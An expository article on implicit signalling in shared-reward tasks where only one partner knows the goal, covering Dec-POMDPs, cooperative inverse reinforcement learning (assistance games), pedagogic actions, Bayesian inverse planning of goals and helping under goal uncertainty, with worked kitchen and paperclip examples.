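# Implicit signalling in cooperative tasks where only one partner knows the goal

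## What it means for one partner alone to know the goal

Implicit signalling is communication through actions that also get a job done. It comes up when two agents want the same result, but only one knows what it is, and they either cannot talk or lose something by talking. The partner who knows the goal has to act in ways that both advance the task and reveal the goal to the other partner, who has to work it out by watching.

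In about the simplest case, two cooks share a kitchen, and only one can see the screen where orders appear. The menu has a tomato soup, made with an onion and two tomatoes, and a mushroom soup, made with an onion and two mushrooms. Neither cook can speak. Both receive the same bonus for each correct soup they serve and nothing for a wrong one. The cook who sees the screen could make the soup alone, but two cooks are faster if the second fetches the right ingredients. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) turned a kitchen of this kind into a test for artificial agents.

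The cook who sees the screen is the *informed partner*, and the other cook is the *uninformed partner*. The soup on the screen is the goal. The bonus is a *shared reward*, meaning that every outcome is worth the same to both cooks, so neither can gain at the other's expense. When the partners are computer programs, "knowing" the goal only means having it as an input. The goal also has to vary, because if the kitchen served tomato soup every night, the uninformed cook could memorize the routine and would never need to watch the other cook.

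Before anyone moves, the uninformed cook gives each soup a probability of one half. These probabilities are the cook's *belief*, and they change with what the cook sees. If the informed cook walks to the tomatoes, tomato soup becomes far more likely. If the informed cook takes an onion, the belief doesn't change, because both soups need one.

How far the uninformed cook's belief should move depends on the informed cook's *policy*, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, given what it has observed. Picking up a tomato reveals the order if the informed cook's policy is to fetch whatever the recipe needs, but reveals nothing if the policy is to tidy the tomatoes away at the start of every shift. The uninformed cook therefore cannot interpret an action without assuming something about the policy behind it, and much of the research on implicit signalling concerns which assumption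 to make.

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the *Dec-POMDP*, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It specifies the agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the chances of passing from one state to another when the agents act, what each agent observes, and a single reward that all of them receive. The order on the screen is just one more part of the state, which the informed cook observes and the uninformed cook does not. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses for itself, from its own history. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, accordingly write a policy as a function from everything an agent has observed and done so far to the probabilities of its next action. Solving the problem means finding the combination of policies, π, with the highest expected total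 reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1. If $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less, so a soup served late is worth less than one served early. The formula scores the two policies together, so fetching the tomatoes early has value as a signal only if the other cook's policy responds to it.

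### How the goal becomes known

The informed cook often does not need to do anything special to reveal the order, because making tomato soup means carrying tomatoes, which anyone watching can see. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained pairs of agents in a kitchen where watching the informed agent work is the partner's main source of information. Once the informed agent comes back to the pot with the ingredient that the recipe requires, its partner can tell which soup to deliver. But the partner has to be able to see this happen, and each agent saw only the squares around it. The two fields of view overlapped in about 262 of the 400 time steps, and even then they shared an average of only 11 of their 50 squares.

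An informed partner can also change what it does because someone is watching. If the onions are nearest, a cook working alone would fetch one first, but a colleague watching this would learn nothing about the goal until the second trip. Fetching a tomato first takes a few extra steps but reveals the goal one trip earlier. The soup needs the tomato anyway, so the cook is still doing the task, but in an order that helps the colleague. Teachers do much the same thing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes teaching from ordinary learning by observation because, in teaching, the more capable agent modifies its own behaviour so that the learner learns better. Fetching the tomato first is an *implicit signal*, a task action that also carries information about the goal, whether or not the cook meant to inform anyone.

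The cooks may instead share a code. By agreement, or through habit formed over many shifts, an onion on the middle counter can mean mushroom soup. Putting it there doesn't help make the soup, and a new cook wouldn't understand the signal. A *convention* is a pairing of signals with meanings that works only because both partners use it. Agents that train together readily develop conventions. In recordings of their trained pairs, Gessler and colleagues found agents placing an ingredient on the middle counter to communicate the recipe. The code failed with a partner from a different training run, and the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. People probably rely on conventions too. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) look for them in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and a hint can convey more than its literal content.

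Some versions of the kitchen also have a button that shows the order to the uninformed cook, but pressing it reduces the shared reward. The display is accurate whatever the cook who pressed it intended, and reading it takes no prior agreement, which makes it a *grounded signal*. Gessler and colleagues use "grounded" only for cases like the button. Benintendi and colleagues also use it for signals that a new partner can work out from the scene itself. In that sense, carrying a tomato to the pot is grounded too, because the recipe connects tomatoes with tomato soup.

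### How this differs from costly signalling and from speaker-listener tasks

Economists use the word "signalling" for a different problem. In 1973 Michael Spence described a job market in which applicants know how able they are and employers do not. Every applicant wants to seem able, so employers have little reason to believe what applicants say about themselves. Completing a hard course is better evidence, because it demands more of a weaker student. Suppose employers pay graduates 10 more, and the effort of the course is as bad as losing 5 for an able student and 15 for a weaker one. Then only able students will take the course, and employers can rely on the diploma. Dafoe and colleagues state the general rule that where agents lack sufficient common interest, nobody can trust what the informed party says, and agents may have to rely on actions that are not worth faking.

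The two cooks don't have this problem. If the informed cook misled the other, they would serve the wrong soup and both lose the bonus, so the uninformed cook can take a signal as sincere even when the sender gives up nothing to send it. This holds only while their interests coincide. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a paper on language models that hold different pieces of information about a common problem, states explicitly that a partner may assume cooperativeness only under a shared goal. Perfect agreement of interests is unusual, and Dafoe and colleagues call it an edge case among problems of cooperation.

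When honesty is not a concern, the remaining difficulty is being understood. Cat & Dog, a guessing game that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models, isolates this difficulty almost completely. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. (She can also quit for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for half a point.) If the two share a code, the light lets them earn the full 10 points. If they don't, the light could mean either animal, and guessing at random earns an average of 0 points, compared with a guaranteed 5 for removing the wall.

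In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, chose "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. In its written reasoning, each model described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Both were playing for the same points, so a more sincere Alice would not have helped. Alice accepts a penalty for removing the wall so that Bob can see the animal for himself, whereas in Spence's job market the burden of taking a hard course is itself the evidence.

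The speaker-listener task, a standard exercise in machine-learning research, comes closer to the kitchen case. The listener must move to the right target, but only the speaker can see which one that is. The partners' interests agree here too, but the speaker's only job is to send messages through a channel made for them. Sending a message therefore takes no time away from other work, and the listener always knows when something is a message.

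The informed cook also has to make the soup, so every step used to show the order is a step lost to cooking, and the cook can always give up on the colleague and make the soup alone. The colleague has to judge whether a detour to the tomatoes was a signal or happened only because someone was standing in front of the onions. The cook does have one advantage over the speaker, which is some existing common ground, the background knowledge that both sides presume. Dafoe et al. point out that a message means nothing without it, even with identical interests and an unlimited channel. A speaker and listener who start with arbitrary symbols have to build all of their common ground, while two cooks who know the same recipes already have some, so a tomato in the hand is informative the first time they work together.

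### Why goals go unstated

When partners can talk easily, it usually makes sense to do so, but people seldom state a goal in full even when they can. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what people leave out of instructions (VLA stands for "vision-language-action", a type of model that controls robots). They showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 tasks that involved moving objects, and asked them to write the instruction they would give to another person. Xu and Wu then counted how many of the required actions, objects and destinations the resulting 750 instructions included.

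For tasks with a single step, people mentioned 95% of the pieces and named 89% directly. For the longest tasks, they mentioned 74% but named only 27% directly, leaving the listener to work out the rest from the scene. The instructions grew only from about 9 words to about 16. People wrote these instructions with no task of their own to attend to, so requests made in the middle of a job are unlikely to be more complete.

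A good request states the essentials and leaves the rest implicit. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a request for a picture that specified every object, shadow and texture might have to be as detailed as the pixels themselves. Problems arise when the person asking leaves out something essential.

The uninformed partner can then ask questions, and well-chosen ones help. M R and colleagues trained an assistant to choose its questions by how much the answers would improve the result. In a study with 76 people, it brought them closer to a reference image with fewer questions. Each question still takes up the other person's time, and *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) counts both follow-up questions and step-by-step instructions as burdens on the human.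 The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) limits its questions for this reason. When someone asks it for a quick Italian dinner, boils water and adds pasta to the pot, the robot infers from watching that they are making pasta, and asks only whether the sauce should be red or white.

A partner that only watches may also run out of time to help, because many goals begin with the same actions, as both soups begin with an onion. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) raises this objection to helpers that act only once their belief has settled on one goal, which can take too long when there are many possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) treats building in the video game Minecraft as an assistance game, a shared-reward game in which only one player knows the reward function. Its assistant faces roughly $10^{400}$ possible building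 plans.

Acting early is also risky, because help towards the wrong goal can leave the pair worse off than no help. But a helper that guesses well can save time. In *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people carried out four household tasks in a simulated home, both alone and with a helper that inferred the goal from their actions. The helper gave a speedup of 19.7% over working alone, though the sample was small and the standard error was large, at 6.3 points. The same helper, running on the same language model before its training in goal inference, gave a speedup of only 2.6%, so most of the benefit came from inferring the goal well rather than from simply having a helper.

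## Why a shared reward leads the informed partner to teach

A helper that guesses the goal well saves time for both partners, so the partner who knows the goal gains by making it easy to guess. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) built a mathematical model around this incentive in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL). Later work usually calls the model an assistance game, though the name CIRL is still common.

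The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. A helper robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of earning reward for the person. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching. But someone who wants the robot to take over the coffee-making would do better to show it where the spare coffee is, even though that doesn't help make this morning's cup.

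### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the informed partner the human (H) and the uninformed partner the robot (R), though both were programs in their experiments. The game is a tuple, or ordered list, of elements:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

In the kitchen with two cooks, the elements would be these:

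- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, which both partners can see, such as where the cooks stand and what is in the pot.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the next state will be $s'$, given the current state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible goals. The actual goal, $\theta$, stays the same throughout the game, and only the human sees it.
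- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both partners receive, which depends on the goal.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and the goal, and both partners know it.
- $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and the goal from $P_0$, and the human learns the goal. At every step, both partners see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. They then receive the reward, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The robot's policy takes past states and actions as input but not past rewards, so the robot cannot work out the goal from them. Some later versions change the order of moves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the human go first in each step, so that the robot can respond to a signal immediately.

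Nothing in the tuple pays the human for teaching or the robot for learning. Both incentives come from the shared reward. Suppose the robot currently holds belief $b$ about the goal. To the human, the value of an action is

$$Q(s, b, a^H; \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma V(s', b'; \theta) \right]$$

where $b'$ is the robot's belief after it has seen the action, and $V$ is the reward that the pair can expect from then on. An action can therefore be valuable because it earns something now, or because it leaves the robot with a belief that leads it to act better later. Because the reward is shared, the robot will use whatever it learns to earn something that the human also receives. An action that the human chooses partly for what it will teach is a *pedagogic action*.

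A separate bonus for teaching could do harm, because the human might then spend time teaching the robot things it cannot use. In the assistance game, information is valuable only to the extent that it improves what the robot does. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that can only design computer chips. The robot could in principle learn everything about a person's preferences, but the best policy is to learn the ones that matter for chip design.

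The human must also be free to choose a policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, in which an assistant also helps someone whose goal it cannot see. That model treats the person as part of the environment, so the person cannot choose whether to teach.

### Reducing two planners to one

The assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, and finding the best policies for a Dec-POMDP is hard in general. Each agent may have seen things the others have not, so it has to consider what they believe, including what they believe about its own beliefs. The running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially.

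An assistance game is easier because the partners see all the same things except the goal. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which replaces the team with an imaginary coordinator that knows only what every agent knows. In the assistance game, the coordinator sees the states and actions but not the goal. At each step it gives the robot an action and the human a *decision rule*, which lists an action for every possible goal. For example, the rule might be "fetch tomatoes if the order is tomato soup, and mushrooms if it is mushroom soup". The human then takes the action listed for the actual order.

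The coordinator is a single agent with a single stream of observations, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP, the one-agent counterpart of a Dec-POMDP. Its hidden state combines the world state and the goal, so it has $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|$ possible values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the original game. The partners don't need a real coordinator. Both know everything it would know, so each can run the same calculation and carry out its own part.

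It follows that the robot can forget most of the past. The best policy in a POMDP depends only on the current probabilities of the hidden states. Here both partners can see the world state, so the goal is the only uncertain part, and the probabilities of the goals are exactly the robot's belief. The best pair of policies can therefore take the form

$$\pi^H(s, b, \theta) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi^R(s, b)$$

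The robot's best action is the same after any two histories that leave it with the same kitchen and the same belief. The human can also compute the robot's belief, because it depends only on what both have seen, so neither has to guess what the other believes. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the decision rule to work out which goals fit the action it saw. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that this update depends on the human's whole policy, which is why the coordinator has to choose an entire rule rather than a single action.

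The reduction leaves the coordinator with very many choices. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a human and a robot who make either a sandwich or tomato soup. At every step, each can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two recipes, the human has 4² = 16 possible decision rules, and combining these with the robot's four actions gives the coordinator 64 choices. With ten recipes, it would have more than four million.

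Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid trying every rule. A planning algorithm already works out how the robot would respond to each human action. Because the human knows the goal, the algorithm can use those responses to calculate the human's best action for each goal, so it only has to search over the robot's four actions. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the times for a version with two ingredients. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The new method also works for humans who do not always choose the best action, as long as the probability of each choice depends only on the values of the available actions, taking into account the robot's later responses.

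Even so, no exact method could list all the building plans that the Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* has to consider. For problems of that size, the reduction is mainly useful for justifying approximate methods that track a belief and ignore the rest of the history.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that teaching can be worth a sacrifice. A human and a robot make office supplies, and $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. A batch of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is worth

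$$\theta p + (1 - \theta) q$$

to both of them. The robot starts out thinking that every value of $\theta$ is equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items, which can be two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees this and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

A human who ignores the robot and simply makes the most valuable pair of items will make two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. Making one of each is equally valuable only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call ignoring the robot in this way an expert demonstration.

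Now suppose the robot is a *literal reader*, which interprets actions as if the human were working alone. If it sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It needs only the average, because the value of a batch changes in proportion to $\theta$. At 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5, while 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5. Then 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of one kind only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

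A human who knows how the robot will respond is really choosing between three totals:

| Human makes | Robot's average for θ | Robot makes | Total | Value to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

The human is indifferent between the top two rows when

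$$92(1 - \theta) = 51, \quad \text{so} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By the same reasoning, the human is indifferent between the bottom two rows when $92\theta = 51$, or $\theta = 51/92 \approx 0.554$. The human should make one of each when $\theta$ is between the previous threshold and this one.

When $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so making one of each reduces the immediate reward by 0.02. But it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The later gain of 4.1 is about 200 times the immediate loss.

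The robot has no reason to change its responses when the human starts to teach. If the human makes two staples, the robot can now infer that $\theta$ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, and making 90 staples is still its best reply. If the human makes one of each, $\theta$ is now between 41/92 and 51/92. The average is still 0.5, so making 50 of each remains best. Each policy is the best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

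The same can't be said of the expert demonstration. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to a policy $\pi$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there are games in which

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

Even when the robot expects an expert who works alone, and responds as well as possible to such an expert, the human may do better by acting differently. The theorem shows only that such games exist. In the paperclip game, teaching changes the human's action for about 11% of the possible goals and raises the expected total across all goals only from 69 to about 69.3.

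One of the paper's NIPS 2016 reviewers asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different options. In this example, it does. The robot makes 100 items if it makes both kinds and 90 if it makes only one, while the human always makes two. If the human could make 18 of one kind or 10 of each, in the same proportions as the robot, an expert working alone would already make 10 of each whenever $\theta$ was between 4/9 and 5/9. The human would want the robot to make 50 of each for exactly those values, so the human would gain nothing by deviating from the expert's choice.

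### Demonstrations on a grid

The partners do not always need different options, as a navigation experiment in the same paper shows. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game while the robot's learning program observes. The program then takes control from a random square. Both can make the same moves, but the human's demonstration starts in the middle of the map, while the program may start anywhere. The program therefore needs information about more of the map than the human's own best route would reveal.

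The reward on each square depended on its distance from a few landmarks, whose positions both partners knew. Only the human knew how good or bad it was to be near each landmark. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 such reward functions at random for maps with 3 landmarks and for maps with 10, and tested two kinds of demonstration on each. The expert demonstration collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstration followed the path $\tau$ that maximized

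$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta \, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The vector $\phi(\tau)$ records how much time the path spends near each landmark, so the first term is the reward collected on the way. The vector $\phi_\theta$ is the record the robot would expect, on average, from someone with goal $\theta$. The second term penalizes paths that would give the robot the wrong impression of the goal, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty.

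On one map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the best spot was. The instructive path passed through both areas and gave the robot a much more accurate picture of the map.

The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred reward function instead of the true one. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports that with 3 landmarks, average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With 10 landmarks, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3. Although regret fell by almost three quarters in this harder case, the distance between the robot's estimate of the rewards and their true values fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Apparently the instructive demonstrations taught the robot what it needed to choose good routes without teaching it the whole reward function.

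These figures overstate the practical value of teaching. Regret covers only the robot's half of the game, so it leaves out any reward the human gave up during the demonstration. The simulated human also knew exactly how the robot would draw its conclusions. One NIPS reviewer complained that the paper had no experiment with real data. Another asked whether the result could be due to allowing only one demonstration. That concern seems reasonable, because an expert who could start from several places would reveal more of the map without trying to teach.

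A follow-up experiment kept the instructive demonstrations but varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, because any path is equally likely under any goal. A robot that expects perfect behaviour is also hard to teach, because many reward functions have the same best path and the human cannot show the robot which one is right. Regret was lowest when the robot expected sensible but somewhat noisy behaviour. The benefit came from giving the simulated human more ways to show differences between goals, since that human was not making careless mistakes.

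Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if they are somewhat less efficient. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell mentioned that some people already do something similar with recommender systems when they avoid clicking on an item because the system would then show them more like it.

### The assumption of prior agreement

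The reduction finds the best pair of policies by choosing both at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to programming the human as well as the robot, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". The optimal pair is the best the partners could choose if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the goal. The paper leaves open how two independent partners would arrive at such policies.

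A shared reward does not by itself ensure that the partners communicate successfully, as an example in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows. A human demonstrates a route on ground without lava, and the robot will later have to decide whether to enter an area with lava. The human has one of two equally likely goals, which differ only in that lava is good under one and equally bad under the other. Several routes are equally good for the demonstration, so the human can use the choice of route to tell the robot about the lava without losing any reward. But any of these routes could stand for either message, and if the partners adopt opposite pairings, the robot will enter the lava exactly when it should stay out. They can also get stuck without any signal, because if the human picks among the best routes at random and the robot ignores the choice, neither can raise the expected reward by changing strategy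 alone.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, show that partners can learn to coordinate if they play often enough. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the robot responds, and both see the reward. The two follow separate learning algorithms and have no prior agreement about what actions mean. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most experts believe is false.

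The learning can be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rounds must grow 16-fold to halve the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall from that 63%. A fourfold increase is enough if the partners start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into robot policies.

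## How the uninformed partner infers the goal and acts before it is sure

Partners who meet for a single task have no time to learn each other's habits, so the uninformed partner has to start with an assumption about how the informed partner chooses actions. The usual assumption is that people pursue their goals fairly efficiently. The uninformed partner can then infer the goal by working out which one would make the observed actions sensible. This is called *inverse planning* because ordinary planning works from a goal to the actions that achieve it.

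To turn "fairly efficiently" into probabilities, let $Q_g(s, a)$ be the total reward that the informed partner can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursuing goal $g$ as well as possible. The observer assumes that the informed partner chooses $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s, a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s, a')}}$$

The Boltzmann, or softmax, likelihood makes better actions more probable but gives even a bad action some chance. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly differences in value affect the informed partner's choices. At β = 0, the partner acts at random. At a very high β, the partner almost always takes the best action, so a single step that is inefficient for a goal can nearly rule that goal out. Because β multiplies the rewards, its value can only be interpreted relative to their scale.

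When the observer sees an action, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(g) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\, b(g')}$$

Suppose that the tomatoes are on the left of the kitchen and the mushrooms on the right, and that the two soups are equally likely. If the order is tomato soup, a step left is worth 2 more than a step right. If it is mushroom soup, a step left is worth 2 less. With β = 1, the chance of a step left is

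$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} \approx 0.88$$

under tomato soup and 0.12 under mushroom soup. Because the soups started out equally likely, one step left raises the belief in tomato soup from 0.5 to 0.88. Each step left multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a second one raises the belief to 0.98. A step right would then bring it back to 0.88. If the cook had instead walked forward to the onions, which both soups need equally, the belief would have stayed at 0.5.

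With β = 0.5, the first step left would have raised the belief only to 0.73, and with β = 3, to above 0.99. The difference comes only from the observer's assumption, since the cook behaves the same way in each case. An observer that reasons this way takes the cook's actions literally, so it misses anything the cook adds for the observer's benefit.

### How people judge goals

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements follow this pattern. They showed 16 people animations described as aliens walking towards one of three marked places in a simple maze. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

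In some mazes, the alien walked around a wall. If the wall was solid, people thought the alien was about equally likely to be heading for either of two places beyond it. If the wall had a gap that led more directly to one of those places, they rated that place much less likely, because an alien going there would have used the gap. The route was the same in both cases, so people must have compared it with other routes the alien could have taken.

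Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models of an observer. Three used inverse planning, each with a different definition of a goal. The fourth was a simple rule based only on the latest movement. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the route and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched complete routes and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting place. The table gives each model's average correlation with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

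| Model of the observer | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

For judging the current goal, the simple rule did almost as well as the best inverse-planning model, because most routes pointed to the same goal under either. The difference appeared when the alien's latest steps fitted two goals equally well. Under the simple rule the two were about equally likely, but people rated one nearly twice as likely as the other because of how the alien had gone around the wall earlier.

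No single model was best at everything. To predict a new route, an observer had to recognize that an alien that kept passing through the same spot probably meant to go there. Only the model with stops could represent this. The best-fitting β also depended on the model. In the first experiment, it was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2 for the model with changing goals. An observer that cannot represent a change of mind has to treat it as carelessness, so a low β may reflect a gap in the observer's model rather than the person's carelessness.

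The results support inverse planning as a description of how people interpret movements in small mazes with goals they have been told about. But the participants only watched, and the aliens had no reason to inform or mislead them.

### Where the inference goes wrong

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the observer's list. If the list contains tomato soup and mushroom soup but the cook is making onion soup, the observer will still infer one of the two listed soups, perhaps tomato because the cook passed the tomatoes on the way to the sink. A longer list helps, but the observer has to work out a plan for every goal on it, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the fixed list with candidates suggested by what the observer sees. In a game where an agent spells words with lettered blocks,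 an i on top of an n suggests "pink", and the observer then uses Bayesian inference to compare the suggested words.

An observer can also fail to infer a goal because it did not consider the agent's way of reaching it. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, study a learner that assumes agents move perfectly efficiently on a grid. When it sees an agent move right twice and then up, it can rule out goals in the leftmost columns and the bottom row without knowing where the agent started. The learner could save computation by checking only some of the efficient policies, but if it leaves out the one the agents use, it can no longer infer the goal.

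The Boltzmann formula also allows for only some of the mistakes that real people make. It assumes that people know the value of every action and sometimes pick a worse one at random, which describes a slip of the hand better than a failure to think ahead. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested this with a puzzle in which an agent wants one of three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the agent unlocks the first door on the way to the red gem before collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the next door.

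People recognized that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would never reach it. At that moment, the Boltzmann observer assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow gem, the only one still within reach, because an agent that had planned the whole route would hardly ever waste the key. In the block-spelling game, people likewise recognized that an agent that spelled "paer" meant "pear".

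Alanqary and colleagues replaced the Boltzmann agent with one that plans a limited number of steps ahead, acts, and plans again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) had already used such an agent to infer goals from backtracking and irreversible failures. In the gem puzzle, the new model's judgements correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. It did slightly worse than simpler models on examples where the agent only took a few wrong steps, so its advantage came from recognizing bad plans.

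A cook who never touches the mushrooms may not want them, or may be unable to reach them. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, built a robot that considers both explanations. A person and the robot fill a shopping basket, but only the person knows the list, and each is unable to pick up certain items. The robot maintains a belief about the list and keeps updating its estimate of how likely the person is to succeed at each action, based on past successes and failures. It also tracks what the person thinks the robot can do. It outperformed a standard planner with no model of abilities in simulation, and earned higher rewards with real people. However, it still modelled the person as following a fixed policy.

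False beliefs cause a similar problem. If a cook walks to an empty shelf because the tomatoes used to be there, an observer who knows that they have moved may conclude that the cook doesn't want tomatoes. The models in Baker and colleagues' experiments would make this mistake, because they assume that the agent can see everything. A fuller model would infer the cook's beliefs and goal together, but then many more combinations of the two could explain the same walk.

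Even with a perfect model of the cook, the observer cannot tell two goals apart while they require the same steps, as when both soups need an onion. It can only wait until the steps differ, unless the informed partner moves in a way that reveals the goal sooner.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Steps that reveal nothing about the goal are often the easiest to help with. If both soups need an onion, the uninformed cook can fetch one without knowing the order. The robot in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) likewise moves towards several possible goals at once instead of waiting until it is confident of one.

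An earlier paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), gives a simple way to find such actions. The robot works out the value of each action under each goal, and averages the values according to its belief:

$$Q(b, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(a)$$

Suppose that fetching an onion saves 3 steps whichever soup was ordered. Fetching a vegetable used in only one soup saves 6 steps if that soup was ordered and wastes 4 if it wasn't. If the helper thinks the probability $p$ of tomato soup is 0.5, fetching either soup's own vegetable saves an average of (6 − 4)/2 = 1 step, so the helper should get the onion. Tomatoes become the better choice when $p$ passes 0.7, where $6p - 4(1 - p)$ equals 3.

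A helper could instead pick one goal at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each goal is, and act as if that goal were certain. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this with averaging over goals in puzzles with keys and doors. When the quickest plan for the most likely goal would put another likely goal out of reach, averaging keeps both reachable, while the random pick can lead the helper to make one unreachable. But averaging depends on the helper's beliefs being roughly right. In one puzzle where the inferences were wrong, averaging failed, while the random pick sometimes helped by luck.

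How cautious the helper needs to be also depends on who makes the final decision. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes that an assistant acting in someone's place must be more careful to avoid risks than one that only gives advice, because a person can ignore bad advice.

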